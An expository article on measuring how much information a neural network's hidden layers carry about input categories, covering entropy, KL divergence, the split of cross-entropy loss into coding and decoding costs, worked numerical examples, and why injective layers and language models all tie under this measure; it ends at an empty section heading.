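# Mutual information between categories and hidden layers as a measure of representation quality

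## Categories, hidden layers and mutual information

Category information measures how much a hidden layer of a neural network reveals about the class of its input. A classifier, such as a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, passes each input through a series of hidden layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. A final step converts the last list into a probability for each class. Engineers mostly judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly.

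Accuracy scores the whole network. If a network that distinguishes two animals gets a tenth of the photographs wrong, some hidden layer may have blurred the difference between the animals, or the final step may make poor use of a layer in which the difference is still clear. Some of the photographs may also be too dark for anyone to tell. To find where a trained network goes wrong, or which of its layers to reuse for another task, one has to measure how well each layer's activity captures the distinction between the classes. Mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, measures this in definite units. No layer can carry more information about the class than the raw input did, so the input serves as the point of comparison.

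### The chain from category to prediction

The notation comes from Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, a theoretical paper by two Paris researchers who work between physics and neuroscience. The category Y is the class label, a random variable with M possible values, and P(y) is the probability that category y occurs. The input S is the raw data, for instance the pixels of a photograph. Each category has its own distribution P(s|y) over possible inputs. The representation R is the activity of one hidden layer in response to the input. The readout g turns a particular activity r into M numbers g(y|r), which are non-negative, add up to one, and serve as estimates of the true probabilities P(y|s). Together they form a chain:

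Y → S → R → g

It may seem odd to put the category first, when the network's job is to arrive at it last. The arrows describe how the data come about. The world picks a category, then an example of it, and the network responds to the example. They also encode an assumption, that the layer depends on the category only through the input:

P(r|y) = ∫ P(r|s) P(s|y) ds

The label affects the network's activations only through the input. The formalism applies to any hidden layer, but an early layer needs a separately trained probe as its readout, because the network's own last layer takes a different input.

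Y can remain uncertain even when s is known exactly. Vowels are a standard example, because the sounds that speakers produce for two neighbouring vowels overlap, and a sound in the overlap can belong to either. The step from S to R may add further randomness. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal assume weakly noisy activities, whereas most networks in use always return the same r for the same s. This difference matters a good deal when estimating the information.

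### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy measures the uncertainty about the category before anyone looks at the layer:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

The sum runs over the M categories. Entropy is zero when one category is certain and reaches its maximum, ln M, when all are equally likely. The conditional entropy H(Y|R) is the uncertainty that remains on average for an observer who knows the layer's activity. To compute it, one takes the entropy of the probabilities P(y|r) for each activity r and averages over all the activities that occur. The mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

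I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

Entropy and mutual information are measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Lecture notes from the National University of Singapore compare the choice to measuring a distance in metres or miles. To convert bits to nats, multiply by ln 2, about 0.693. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a digit drawn from ten equally likely values has an entropy of 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats.

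Take a balanced two-way label, half cats and half dogs, and a detector that names the right animal 90% of the time, whichever animal it is. Before the detector responds, the uncertainty is one bit. Afterwards the named animal has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves an entropy of

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

The detector therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label, or 0.368 nats. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* uses the same error rate in its example of a faulty disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten. An error rate of one tenth removes almost half of the information because nobody can tell which answers are wrong, so every answer is uncertain.

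Accuracy alone does not determine how much information a detector carries about the category. Another detector is always right on 80% of the photographs and returns a blank for the rest. If its user guesses the blanks by coin toss, the accuracy is again 90%. This detector carries 0.8 bits, because all the uncertainty is confined to the photographs it leaves blank.

Two further quantities concern the readout. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a set of predicted probabilities Q lies from the true probabilities P:

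D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)]

The KL divergence is never negative, is zero only if P and Q agree, and generally changes when P and Q are exchanged. The cross-entropy, −Σ P(y) ln Q(y), equals the entropy of P plus this divergence. Suppose a readout receives the 90% detector's output and reports 99% confidence in the named animal every time. The KL divergence between the true 0.9 and the reported 0.99 is 0.208 bits, and the cross-entropy is 0.469 + 0.208 = 0.677 bits. Accuracy and the detector's information of 0.531 bits are unchanged. The extra 0.208 bits come entirely from the readout's overstated confidence.

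Cross-entropy is also the usual training loss for classifiers. For each training example the loss is −ln g(y|r), where y is the correct label, so the loss is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Averaged over the data, the loss is exactly the sum of the uncertainty about the category that remains given the input, the category information that the layer has lost, and the error of the readout.

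Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of category and activity and the distribution that the two would have if they were unrelated:

I(Y;R) = Σ P(y) ∫ P(r|y) ln [P(r|y)/P(r)] dr

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* credit this form to Robert Fano and an earlier one to Shannon. Fano's form suits hidden layers because it works when one variable is a discrete label and the other is a vector of continuous numbers. Mutual information is symmetric, so the layer provides as much information about the category as the category does about the layer. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy of the label. A one-to-one transformation of the layer leaves I(Y;R) unchanged, even if it makes the classes far harder to pick out. I(Y;R) therefore measures what an ideal observer could learn about the category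 from the layer, regardless of how difficult it is to learn.

### The measure and its ceiling

The score of a layer is I(Y;R), read against I(Y;S), the information that the raw input carries about the category. The quantities stand in a fixed order:

I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;S) ≤ H(Y) ≤ ln M

The first inequality is the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. I(Y;S) is therefore an upper bound on the information about Y in any layer of the network.

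A layer's score is hard to interpret without knowing the ceiling, which is the amount of information the photographs themselves carry about the category. If an ideal observer can name the animal in 98% of the cat and dog photographs, with the same small doubt about each one, the ceiling is 0.859 bits. A layer that carries 0.531 bits, like the 90% detector, has then kept about 62% of the available information and lost 0.328 bits. If the photographs are blurry and even the ideal observer is right only 90% of the time, again with equal doubt about each one, the ceiling falls to 0.531 bits, and a layer with the same score has lost nothing.

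In practice researchers often use H(Y) as the maximum, because they can compute it from the class frequencies alone. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) compares the texture information in five layers of each of twelve image networks. The images come from 47 texture classes, so the maximum is log₂ 47, about 5.5 bits. The study groups each layer's texture statistics into 47 clusters, rather than using the raw activities, and computes the mutual information between true class and cluster. This makes the calculation manageable because both variables are discrete, but a cluster label drops every distinction within the cluster, so a low score may reflect the clustering more than the layer. If some of the textures look alike, the images also carry less than 5.5 bits of information about the class, and no layer could reach the maximum.

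### Information about the category and about the whole input

I(Y;R) differs from I(S;R), the information that the layer retains about the input as a whole. A photograph of a cat also records the colour of the sofa, the angle of the light and the grain of the camera sensor. Any of these details that the layer retains count towards I(S;R), but they count towards I(Y;R) only if they help to tell cats from dogs. For a balanced two-way label, I(Y;R) cannot exceed one bit, while I(S;R) may run to thousands of bits and is infinite for a continuous input that the layer copies without noise. A layer that held only the true probability of "cat" given the photograph would keep all the category information and little else. A layer that preserved the background in detail but lost the animal could have high I(S;R) and low I(Y;R).

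Some theories of learning use the two quantities together. The information bottleneck, a method due to Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek, minimises I(S;R) − β I(Y;R) over representations R, where β sets the weight of category information relative to compression. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly describes the aim as keeping information about the label while discarding information about the input. Using category information alone corresponds, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal point out, to the limit in which β grows without bound and compression no longer counts. A layer that copies its input therefore reaches the maximum, as does one that keeps only what is relevant to the category.

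### Origins

The earliest work on judging a layer by the information it transmits did not involve categories. Linsker's 1988 paper, *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, proposed that each layer of a perceptual system develops to convey as much information as possible about the signals it receives, given noise and limits on its connections. Linsker, then at IBM, had been simulating layers of cells whose connections changed according to correlations in their activity. The cells came to respond to contrast and edge orientation, much like cells in the early stages of mammalian vision, and Linsker wanted to know what such a process might be optimising. The proposed answer was "maximum information preservation", or infomax, which in the present notation maximises I(S;R). Linsker later classed infomax as an unsupervised strategy, driven by the statistics of the inputs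 rather than by a desired output.

Categories entered this line of research in 2007, through work on the brain. In *From Exemplar Theory to Population Coding and Back*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal considered a listener identifying vowels. Each vowel corresponds to a distribution over acoustic features, and a population of noisy neurons, each with its own preferred sound, encodes what the listener hears. They scored the population by the mutual information between the vowel categories and the neural activity, which cannot exceed the information the sound carries about the category. Under mild assumptions, the gap between the two closes as the number of neurons grows. They derived a formula for the gap in a large but finite population, which implies that an efficient code devotes more neurons to the boundaries between categories. Their poster of the same year, *Population Coding Of Categories*,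 sets out the chain from category to stimulus to neural response to estimate. At this stage, the theory assumed no particular method for decoding the estimate from the neural response.

*Perception of categories* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2011; journal version 2012) analyzes the readout, in which decoding neurons estimate the probability of each category given the stimulus. It uses the KL divergence to measure the error in these estimates. The best possible readout outputs P(y|r), and the remaining error is exactly I(Y;S) − I(Y;R). Theorists had previously chosen mutual information as a sensible criterion, but this result derived it from the goal of making good predictions.

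In a small simulation, fourteen model neurons encoded stimuli from two bell-shaped categories, which overlap so much that even a perfect observer would misclassify about 9% of the stimuli. After training on labelled examples, the readout's responses to a stimulus near the boundary clustered around the true probability, with a spread close to the theoretical prediction. The paper also noted that a readout can be optimal for a coding layer that is not itself optimal. It used this point to interpret data on vowel perception, assuming that native speakers of a language have codes well adapted to its vowels and that foreign speakers do not.

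Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, then studied artificial networks, from toy models to deep image classifiers. They looked for categorical perception, the effect in which two stimuli from different categories are easier to tell apart than two equally distant stimuli from the same category. The effect appeared after training and grew stronger with depth. The experiments tracked distances between activities and an index of how cleanly each layer separates the categories, both of which are stand-ins for the theoretical quantities. Category information cannot increase from one layer to the next, so the stronger effect in deeper layers reflects the category's greater prominence in the layer's geometry rather than a gain in information.

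In the workshop paper *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2023) divided the cost into a coding component and a decoding component. The 2025 paper in *Physical Review E* extends the theory to multilayer networks with high-dimensional inputs and ties it to the cross-entropy loss that engineers already use. Earlier versions assumed that the coding layer receives a few relevant features, as a late stage of the brain might, but here the network has to find them itself. Minimising this loss leads to infomax, with the category in place of the input. However, the derivation concerns the full distribution of the data, not what a network learns from a finite set of examples. The numerical illustrations use artificial data and the MNIST handwritten digits.

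Other studies have made similar measurements by building on Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky's treatment of a deep network's layers as a chain of random variables. *Energy-Efficient Information Representation in MNIST Classification Using Biologically Inspired Learning* (2026) uses this approach to compare learning rules. The study trains a network under each rule, freezes a hidden layer, and attaches a second, noisy network to estimate the information the frozen layer holds.

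## Splitting the training loss into a coding cost and a decoding cost

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show in a few lines of algebra that the expected cross-entropy loss is the sum of the uncertainty about the category given the input, the category information lost by the layer, and the readout's error. The derivation requires a finite set of categories and the chain Y → S → R → g, but no particular type of network or data distribution.

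### From cross-entropy to the Bayes cost

Suppose an input s produces the activity r. Ideally the readout would output the true category probabilities P(y|s), but it outputs g(y|r). The KL divergence between them is the cost of this one prediction:

C(s,r) = D(P(Y|s) ‖ g(Y|r))

The Bayes cost C is the average of this quantity, taken first over the activities that s can produce and then over the inputs:

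C = ∫∫ P(s) P(r|s) Σ P(y|s) ln [P(y|s)/g(y|r)] dr ds

The logarithm of the ratio is a difference of two logarithms. The part with ln P(y|s) does not involve r, and its average is −H(Y|S). This leaves

C = −H(Y|S) − ∫∫ P(s) P(r|s) Σ P(y|s) ln g(y|r) dr ds

Nobody can train a network on this formula directly, because the true probabilities P(y|s) are unknown. A training example comes with a single label y, and its loss is −ln g(y|r). To get the expected loss L, draw a category with probability P(y), then an input from P(s|y), then an activity from P(r|s):

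L = −Σ P(y) ∫∫ P(s|y) P(r|s) ln g(y|r) dr ds

By Bayes' rule, P(y)P(s|y) equals P(s)P(y|s). Substituting this turns L into the last term of the expression for C, so

L = C + H(Y|S)

H(Y|S) depends on the data, not the network, so minimising cross-entropy on plain labels is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the true probabilities, even though the training examples don't include those probabilities. For example, if half of the photographs at a certain level of darkness show cats and the other half show dogs, each is still labelled either "cat" or "dog", but the expected loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of 50%.

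The constant also makes a raw loss value hard to interpret. A loss of 0.5 bits is the best possible result if the inputs leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the category, but a poor result if the inputs determine the category. H(Y|S) is irreducible only for a given kind of input, so a sharper camera can lower it even though a better network cannot. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) adds the state of the world behind the input to the chain and splits the constant into uncertainty that a richer input would remove and uncertainty that would remain.

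### Separating the layer from the readout

In the formula for L, the input appears only in the product P(s|y)P(r|s), whose integral over s is P(r|y). A second use of Bayes' rule, P(y)P(r|y) = P(r)P(y|r), then gives

L = −∫ P(r) Σ P(y|r) ln g(y|r) dr

The input has dropped out. What remains is the average cross-entropy between P(Y|r), the true category probabilities given the activity, and the readout's output. Adding and subtracting the conditional entropy H(Y|R) separates the uncertainty from the readout's error:

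L = H(Y|R) + ∫ P(r) D(P(Y|r) ‖ g(Y|r)) dr

Now subtract H(Y|S) from both sides. The left side becomes C. On the right, H(Y|R) − H(Y|S) equals I(Y;S) − I(Y;R), because each mutual information is H(Y) minus the corresponding conditional entropy. The result is

C = [I(Y;S) − I(Y;R)] + ∫ P(r) D(P(Y|r) ‖ g(Y|r)) dr

The bracket is the coding cost and the integral is the decoding cost.

The readout appears only in the decoding cost. If the readout is flexible enough to represent P(y|r), this cost falls to zero when g(y|r) = P(y|r), and the Bayes cost then equals the coding cost. Since the data fix I(Y;S), the coding cost is lowest when the layers maximise I(Y;R).

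Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive the same kind of split for every proper loss, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), a paper on text representations, writes the squared-error version as the sum of the error of the best predictor that sees the input, the increase in that error when the best predictor sees only the representation, and the readout's additional error. With cross-entropy, the middle term is a difference of mutual informations, so it is measured in bits or nats.

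### The data processing inequality

For the split to be useful, the coding cost must never be negative. The proof uses conditional mutual information,

I(Y;S|R) = H(Y|R) − H(Y|S,R),

which is the information that the input adds about the category for an observer who already knows the layer's activity. The chain rule for mutual information allows two ways of writing the information that input and activity carry together:

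I(Y;S,R) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;R|S)

I(Y;S,R) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;S|R)

The term I(Y;R|S) is zero. Once the input is known, any remaining variation in the activity is noise unrelated to the label. Equating the two lines gives

I(Y;S) − I(Y;R) = I(Y;S|R)

The coding cost is thus a conditional mutual information. To see that it cannot be negative, write it as an average over inputs and activities. Because P(y|s,r) = P(y|s),

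I(Y;S|R) = ∫∫ P(s,r) D(P(Y|s) ‖ P(Y|r)) ds dr

KL divergences are never negative, so neither is their average, and I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;S) follows.

The last formula also shows that both parts of the Bayes cost are average KL divergences. The coding cost measures how far the probabilities given the activity lie from the probabilities given the input. The decoding cost measures how far the readout's output lies from the probabilities given the activity. Although KL divergences do not usually add up, these two sum to the average divergence of the readout's output from the probabilities given the input, because P(Y|r) is the average of P(Y|s) over all the inputs that produce r. The sum is therefore exact only after averaging over those inputs, and may fail for any one of them.

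Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the coding cost the grouping term, because it arises when a predictor treats different inputs as one group. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, call it the sufficiency deficit.

The second name refers to the case of equality. The coding cost is zero exactly when P(y|s) = P(y|r) for all inputs and activities that occur together, apart from cases of total probability zero. Statisticians then call R sufficient for Y. A sufficient layer may discard much of the information about the input, as long as it merges only inputs with identical category probabilities. Tavakoli and Bose give an example in which the input is a pair of independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is their product, with its sign flipped in one case out of ten. A layer that computes the product keeps one of the input's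 two bits and all of the category information, 0.531 bits. A layer that copies the first number also keeps one bit of the input, but carries no information about the label, because the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the first number is. Injective layers are also sufficient, since an ideal observer could recover the input from them.

Applying the inequality repeatedly puts the layers of a network in order. With R₁ for the first hidden layer and R_L for the last,

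I(Y;R_L) ≤ … ≤ I(Y;R₁) ≤ I(Y;S) ≤ H(Y) ≤ ln M

I(Y;S) reaches the cap H(Y) only if every input determines its category. The losses between layers add up. For the first two layers,

I(Y;S|R₂) = I(Y;S|R₁) + I(Y;R₁|R₂)

so the coding cost of the second layer is the cost of the first plus whatever disappears between them. Tavakoli and Bose need this identity for an image classifier that turns 32 learned features into ten class probabilities and passes only the probabilities on to later processing. Their theory has to charge the network for the loss at the ten probabilities, which is at least as large as the loss at the 32 features. The ordering also requires that each layer receive its data only from the layer before. If a connection bypasses a layer, a later one may carry category information that the bypassed layer lacks.

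### A worked example in bits

In this example, the category has two values, 0 and 1, and there are four equally likely inputs. The layer has two possible activities, a and b, and maps two inputs to each.

| Input | P(Y=1) given the input | Activity | P(Y=1) given the activity | Readout's output for Y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.9 | a | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| s₂ | 0.6 | a | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| s₃ | 0.4 | b | 0.25 | 0.1 |
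| s₄ | 0.1 | b | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The two categories are equally frequent overall, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits for s₁ and s₄ and 0.971 bits for s₂ and s₃. On average, H(Y|S) = 0.720 bits, and the ceiling is

I(Y;S) = 1 − 0.720 = 0.280 bits

An observer who sees only the activity faces probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which have an entropy of 0.811 bits. Therefore

I(Y;R) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits

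coding cost = 0.280 − 0.189 = 0.091 bits

The layer has lost about a third of the available category information. For the decoding cost, compare the 0.75 that activity a supports with the 0.9 that the readout outputs. Activity b gives the same value by symmetry:

decoding cost = 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.9) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.1) = −0.197 + 0.330 = 0.133 bits

To four decimal places, the Bayes cost is 0.0913 + 0.1332 = 0.2245 bits. Adding H(Y|S) gives an expected cross-entropy of 0.9445 bits, only slightly below the 1 bit for a readout that ignores the input and always outputs 50%.

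The definition of the Bayes cost gives the same total directly. The readout's output happens to be exactly right for s₁ and s₄, so their divergence is zero. For s₂ and s₃ the divergence is 0.449 bits each, and since they make up half of the inputs, the average is again 0.2245 bits. The split holds only on average, as s₁ shows. Merging s₁ with s₂ moves the best available probability for s₁ from 0.9 to 0.75, a divergence of 0.105 bits. This contributes to the coding cost even though the readout's overconfidence happens to move the probability back to 0.9, which makes the final prediction for s₁ exactly right.

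Accuracy doesn't measure any of this. The best guess from the input is right with probability 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 for the four inputs, an average of 75%. The best guess from the activity is also right 75% of the time, because the layer merges only inputs with the same most likely category. The readout makes the same guesses, so its accuracy is 75% too. A user who needs only a yes or no loses nothing, but one who has to decide which cases to send for a second opinion can no longer tell the clear inputs from the doubtful ones.

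Squared error detects both faults but weighs them equally. Merging moves each probability by 0.15, and the overconfident readout moves it by another 0.15, so the layer's and the readout's parts of the loss are both 0.0225. Under cross-entropy, the readout's part is about 46% larger than the layer's, because cross-entropy penalises confident errors more heavily.

### Judging the layers apart from the readout

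With the decomposition, we can tell whether the layers or the readout are at fault, and so decide which to retrain. In the example, a new readout that outputs 0.75 and 0.25 removes the whole decoding cost and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.811 bits, the minimum for any readout attached to this layer. The remaining 0.091 bits of Bayes cost would disappear only if the layer stopped merging s₁ with s₂ and s₃ with s₄.

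The network's predictions alone do not determine the split. Suppose a second network's layer keeps all four inputs distinct, but its readout still outputs 0.9 for s₁ and s₂ and 0.1 for s₃ and s₄. Its outputs match the original network's on every input, so its accuracy and cross-entropy are the same, but its coding cost is zero and its decoding cost is the full 0.2245 bits. Telling the networks apart requires knowing P(Y|r), the best prediction that the layer allows, which in practice means training a new readout on the layer.

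The second network's decoding cost has two sources. The readout merges inputs that the layer had kept apart, which adds 0.091 bits, and it is overconfident about the merged groups, which adds 0.133 bits. Recalibration is the common practice of adjusting a trained network's output probabilities without changing the rest of the network. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that an adjustment based only on the outputs can correct their reliability but cannot restore distinctions they have lost. Recalibrating the second network would therefore reduce its loss by 0.133 bits, whereas retraining its readout on the layer could reduce it by the full 0.2245 bits.

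Good calibration is not evidence of a good representation. In one of their examples, two equally likely inputs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being positive, and the predictor always outputs 0.5. Half of the cases are positive, so the output is perfectly calibrated, but it has lost all 0.531 bits of information that the input carried about the label.

Shah (2026) derives a related result analytically in *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction*. A yes-or-no outcome depends on a signal, and the predictor sees only part of it. The predictor can only rescale and shift that part before converting it into a probability. The excess loss is again the sum of a conditional mutual information and an error due to the restricted readout. Shah studies the limit in which the hidden part of the signal is small and the outcome is nearly deterministic. When the hidden fluctuations are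 at least comparable in size to the narrow zone where the outcome is uncertain, the excess loss depends, to leading order, only on the variance of the hidden part, with the other settings held fixed. The division between lost information and readout error can still depend on the full shape of the hidden part's distribution, so two problems may have nearly the same excess loss for different reasons.

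Training cannot always remove a decoding cost when one readout has to serve data from several sources, such as photographs from two hospitals, because the same activity may call for different probabilities in each. Tavakoli and Bose prove that the best shared readout has an average extra loss of I(Y;source|R), the information that the source adds about the category once the activity is known. Suppose an activity occurs equally often in both hospitals and implies disease with probability 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. The best shared answer is 0.7, and for that activity its loss is on average 0.147 bits higher than with separate readouts. Using a separate readout for each hospital would remove this extra loss, as would a layer that also encodes where the photograph came from.

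### Finite training sets and single training steps

The decomposition holds for any fixed network, however it was trained, as long as the averages run over the full distribution of the data. The training loss is an average over a finite set of examples. The same algebra applies to that set, but the terms lose their meaning. In a typical collection of photographs no image occurs twice, so each input has exactly one label, and the empirical H(Y|S) is zero even if many of the images are ambiguous. Any layer that keeps the training images distinct then has an empirical coding cost of zero. A readout that memorises the labels brings the training loss to zero as well, although the expected loss on new data cannot fall below the true H(Y|S).

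Both costs also change when the distribution does. A layer may merge two inputs that were rare in the original data but become common later. Tavakoli and Bose show that if the category probabilities of each input stay the same and no input becomes more than k times as frequent, the coding cost grows by at most a factor of k.

It is also tempting to conclude that a falling loss means improving layers. Comparing the decomposition at two moments of training gives

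change in coding cost = change in loss + old decoding cost − new decoding cost

The coding cost can therefore rise while the loss falls. One example starts with the network that keeps all four inputs distinct and has an overconfident readout. If an update makes the layer merge the inputs in pairs and changes the readout's probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, the loss falls by 0.133 bits, but the coding cost rises from zero to 0.091 bits.

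A falling loss does guarantee a better layer if the old decoding cost (the KL term) is zero, because the identity then requires the coding cost to fall by at least as much as the loss. *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning* (2020) describes a procedure that would meet this condition. It alternates between fitting the classifier with the encoder fixed, ideally until the decoding cost reaches zero, and improving the encoder with the classifier fixed. Standard training updates both together and has no such guarantee.

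In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) observed the two parts diverging in practice. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the ten-class image collection CIFAR-10 and split its loss on held-out images throughout training. Their split treats the network's output as the representation. Their calibration error is therefore the mismatch between the output probabilities and the true probabilities given that output. Their refinement error is H(Y|output), which equals H(Y|S) plus the category information lost anywhere in the network. They estimated both errors with temperature scaling, which rescales the log-probabilities by a single fitted factor. They used the loss after rescaling as the estimate of refinement error, and the reduction in loss as the estimate of calibration error.

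The calibration and refinement errors reached their minima at different times, and the total loss was lowest when neither error was at its minimum. One possible explanation is that the training set is finite. Once the network separates the training images well, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident. On new images this confidence is excessive and raises the calibration error, while the network's ability to distinguish the classes may still be improving. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend stopping at the lowest refinement error and recalibrating afterwards. In their tests on image data, this gave a lower final loss than stopping at the lowest validation loss and then recalibrating. Temperature scaling corrects only one kind of miscalibration, so any other kind counts towards their estimate of refinement error. Even so, the experiment shows that stopping at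 the lowest validation loss can discard a network that separates the classes better because of miscalibration that is easy to correct.

### The bias-variance decomposition

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also divide the Bayes cost in another way, which applies when the layer is noisy and the same input can lead to different predictions. Let ḡ(y|s) be the average prediction for input s over the noise. The cost for that input is

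C(s) = D(P(Y|s) ‖ ḡ(Y|s)) + Σ P(y|s) {ln ḡ(y|s) − E[ln g(y|r)]}

where E averages over the activities that s can produce. The divergence is the bias, the error of the average prediction. The sum is the variance, the cost of fluctuations around that average, and it cannot be negative because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For small fluctuations it is roughly half the squared relative fluctuation, averaged over the categories. Statisticians usually use such a decomposition for the randomness of the training set, whereas here the randomness comes from noise in the network. It does not separate the layers from the readout. In a network without noise the variance is zero, so the entire 0.2245 bits in the four-input example counts as bias, whether the layer merges the inputs or the readout does.

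The split into bias and variance also depends on the choice of average. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, proves a version for a family of error measures that includes both squared error and the KL divergence. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) explains that the appropriate centre for the KL divergence is the normalised geometric mean of the predictions rather than the ordinary average. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and noise makes the readout output 0.9 half of the time and 0.5 otherwise, so that the average KL divergence is 0.170 bits. The ordinary average is 0.7, which gives zero bias and a variance of 0.170 bits. The geometric mean is 0.75, which gives a bias of 0.009 bits and a variance of 0.161 bits. With the geometric mean, the variance depends only on the predictions, so one can compute it without knowing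 the true probabilities.

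## Choosing where the randomness comes from

A noise-free layer that gives a different activity for every input (an injective layer) loses no category information. All such layers therefore get the same score, trained or untrained. To rank them, a user first has to decide what should count as a loss: noise in the layer, rounding, discarding part of the layer, or a limit on the readout.

### Why injective layers tie

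Suppose that a layer computes R = f(S) and that f is injective. Some function f⁻¹ then recovers the input from the activity. Applying the data processing inequality once in each direction gives

I(Y;S) ≥ I(Y;f(S)) ≥ I(Y;f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(Y;S)

Both ends are the same, so I(Y;R) = I(Y;S), however complicated f⁻¹ may be.

Suppose there are eight equally likely photographs, four of cats and four of dogs, and two layers with a single unit each. In the ordered layer, the cats produce the values 1 to 4 and the dogs 5 to 8. In the scrambled layer, the cats produce the odd numbers from 1 to 8 and the dogs the even ones. Each value identifies one photograph, so both layers carry the full 1 bit about the category. But a readout that compares the value with a single threshold classifies all eight photographs correctly using the ordered layer and at most five using the scrambled one.

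*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) makes the same point more generally. Any random permutation of the input patterns leaves the mutual information unchanged, so mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one.

The tie occurs even without training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, consider noise-free networks with strictly increasing activation functions and a discrete set of inputs. The map from input to layer is then injective for all weights outside a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn weights make it injective with probability 1. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) adds that this is true even of a layer with one neuron. The reason is easiest to see in the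 first layer, where two inputs s and s′ give a neuron the same weighted sum only if the weights w lie on the hyperplane w·(s − s′) = 0. A finite set of inputs has finitely many pairs, so random weights have zero probability of lying on any of these hyperplanes.

Even without added randomness, layers can differ in their mutual information with the categories if the inputs are continuous and a layer is narrow, or if the activation function is flat somewhere. ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero. In such cases the layer gives some different inputs the same output and may lose category information.

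### Injectivity in language models

Text is discrete, so the tie is especially hard to avoid in language models. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) reaches this conclusion for BERT, a model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The paper assumes that no two of these vectors are identical, since there are only countably many sentences and the vectors lie in a continuous space. Under that assumption, BERT's vectors determine the sentence, so they carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. We could therefore use a perfect probe to learn about the language, but not about the representation.

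Their measurements show how far estimates can differ from this result. In eleven languages, they trained probes to predict parts of speech from BERT and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. Since BERT's vector determines the word, it cannot carry less information than fastText's. Yet in six languages the estimate for BERT was lower. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting probes to limited data.

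For decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture of text-generating models, a theorem has since replaced the assumption. In these models, each position has access only to the text up to that point. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. It also requires initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density, and training by finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

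The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, the network can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore avoid a collision for this pair, and for all of the finitely many pairs at once. A gradient step is a smooth map that almost nowhere collapses a region of weights to zero volume, so training does not produce collisions either.

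Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in six trained models, using 100,000 prompts and about five billion pairs, and found none. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They also took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. These tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but their results are consistent with the theorem.

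von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the analysis layer by layer and points out that it describes idealised real-number arithmetic. Gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice, fall outside the guarantee. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to the probabilities that the model outputs for the next token. If prompts have a category, such as the topic of a question, then even these probabilities carry all the category information in the prompt.

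### Recovering the text in practice

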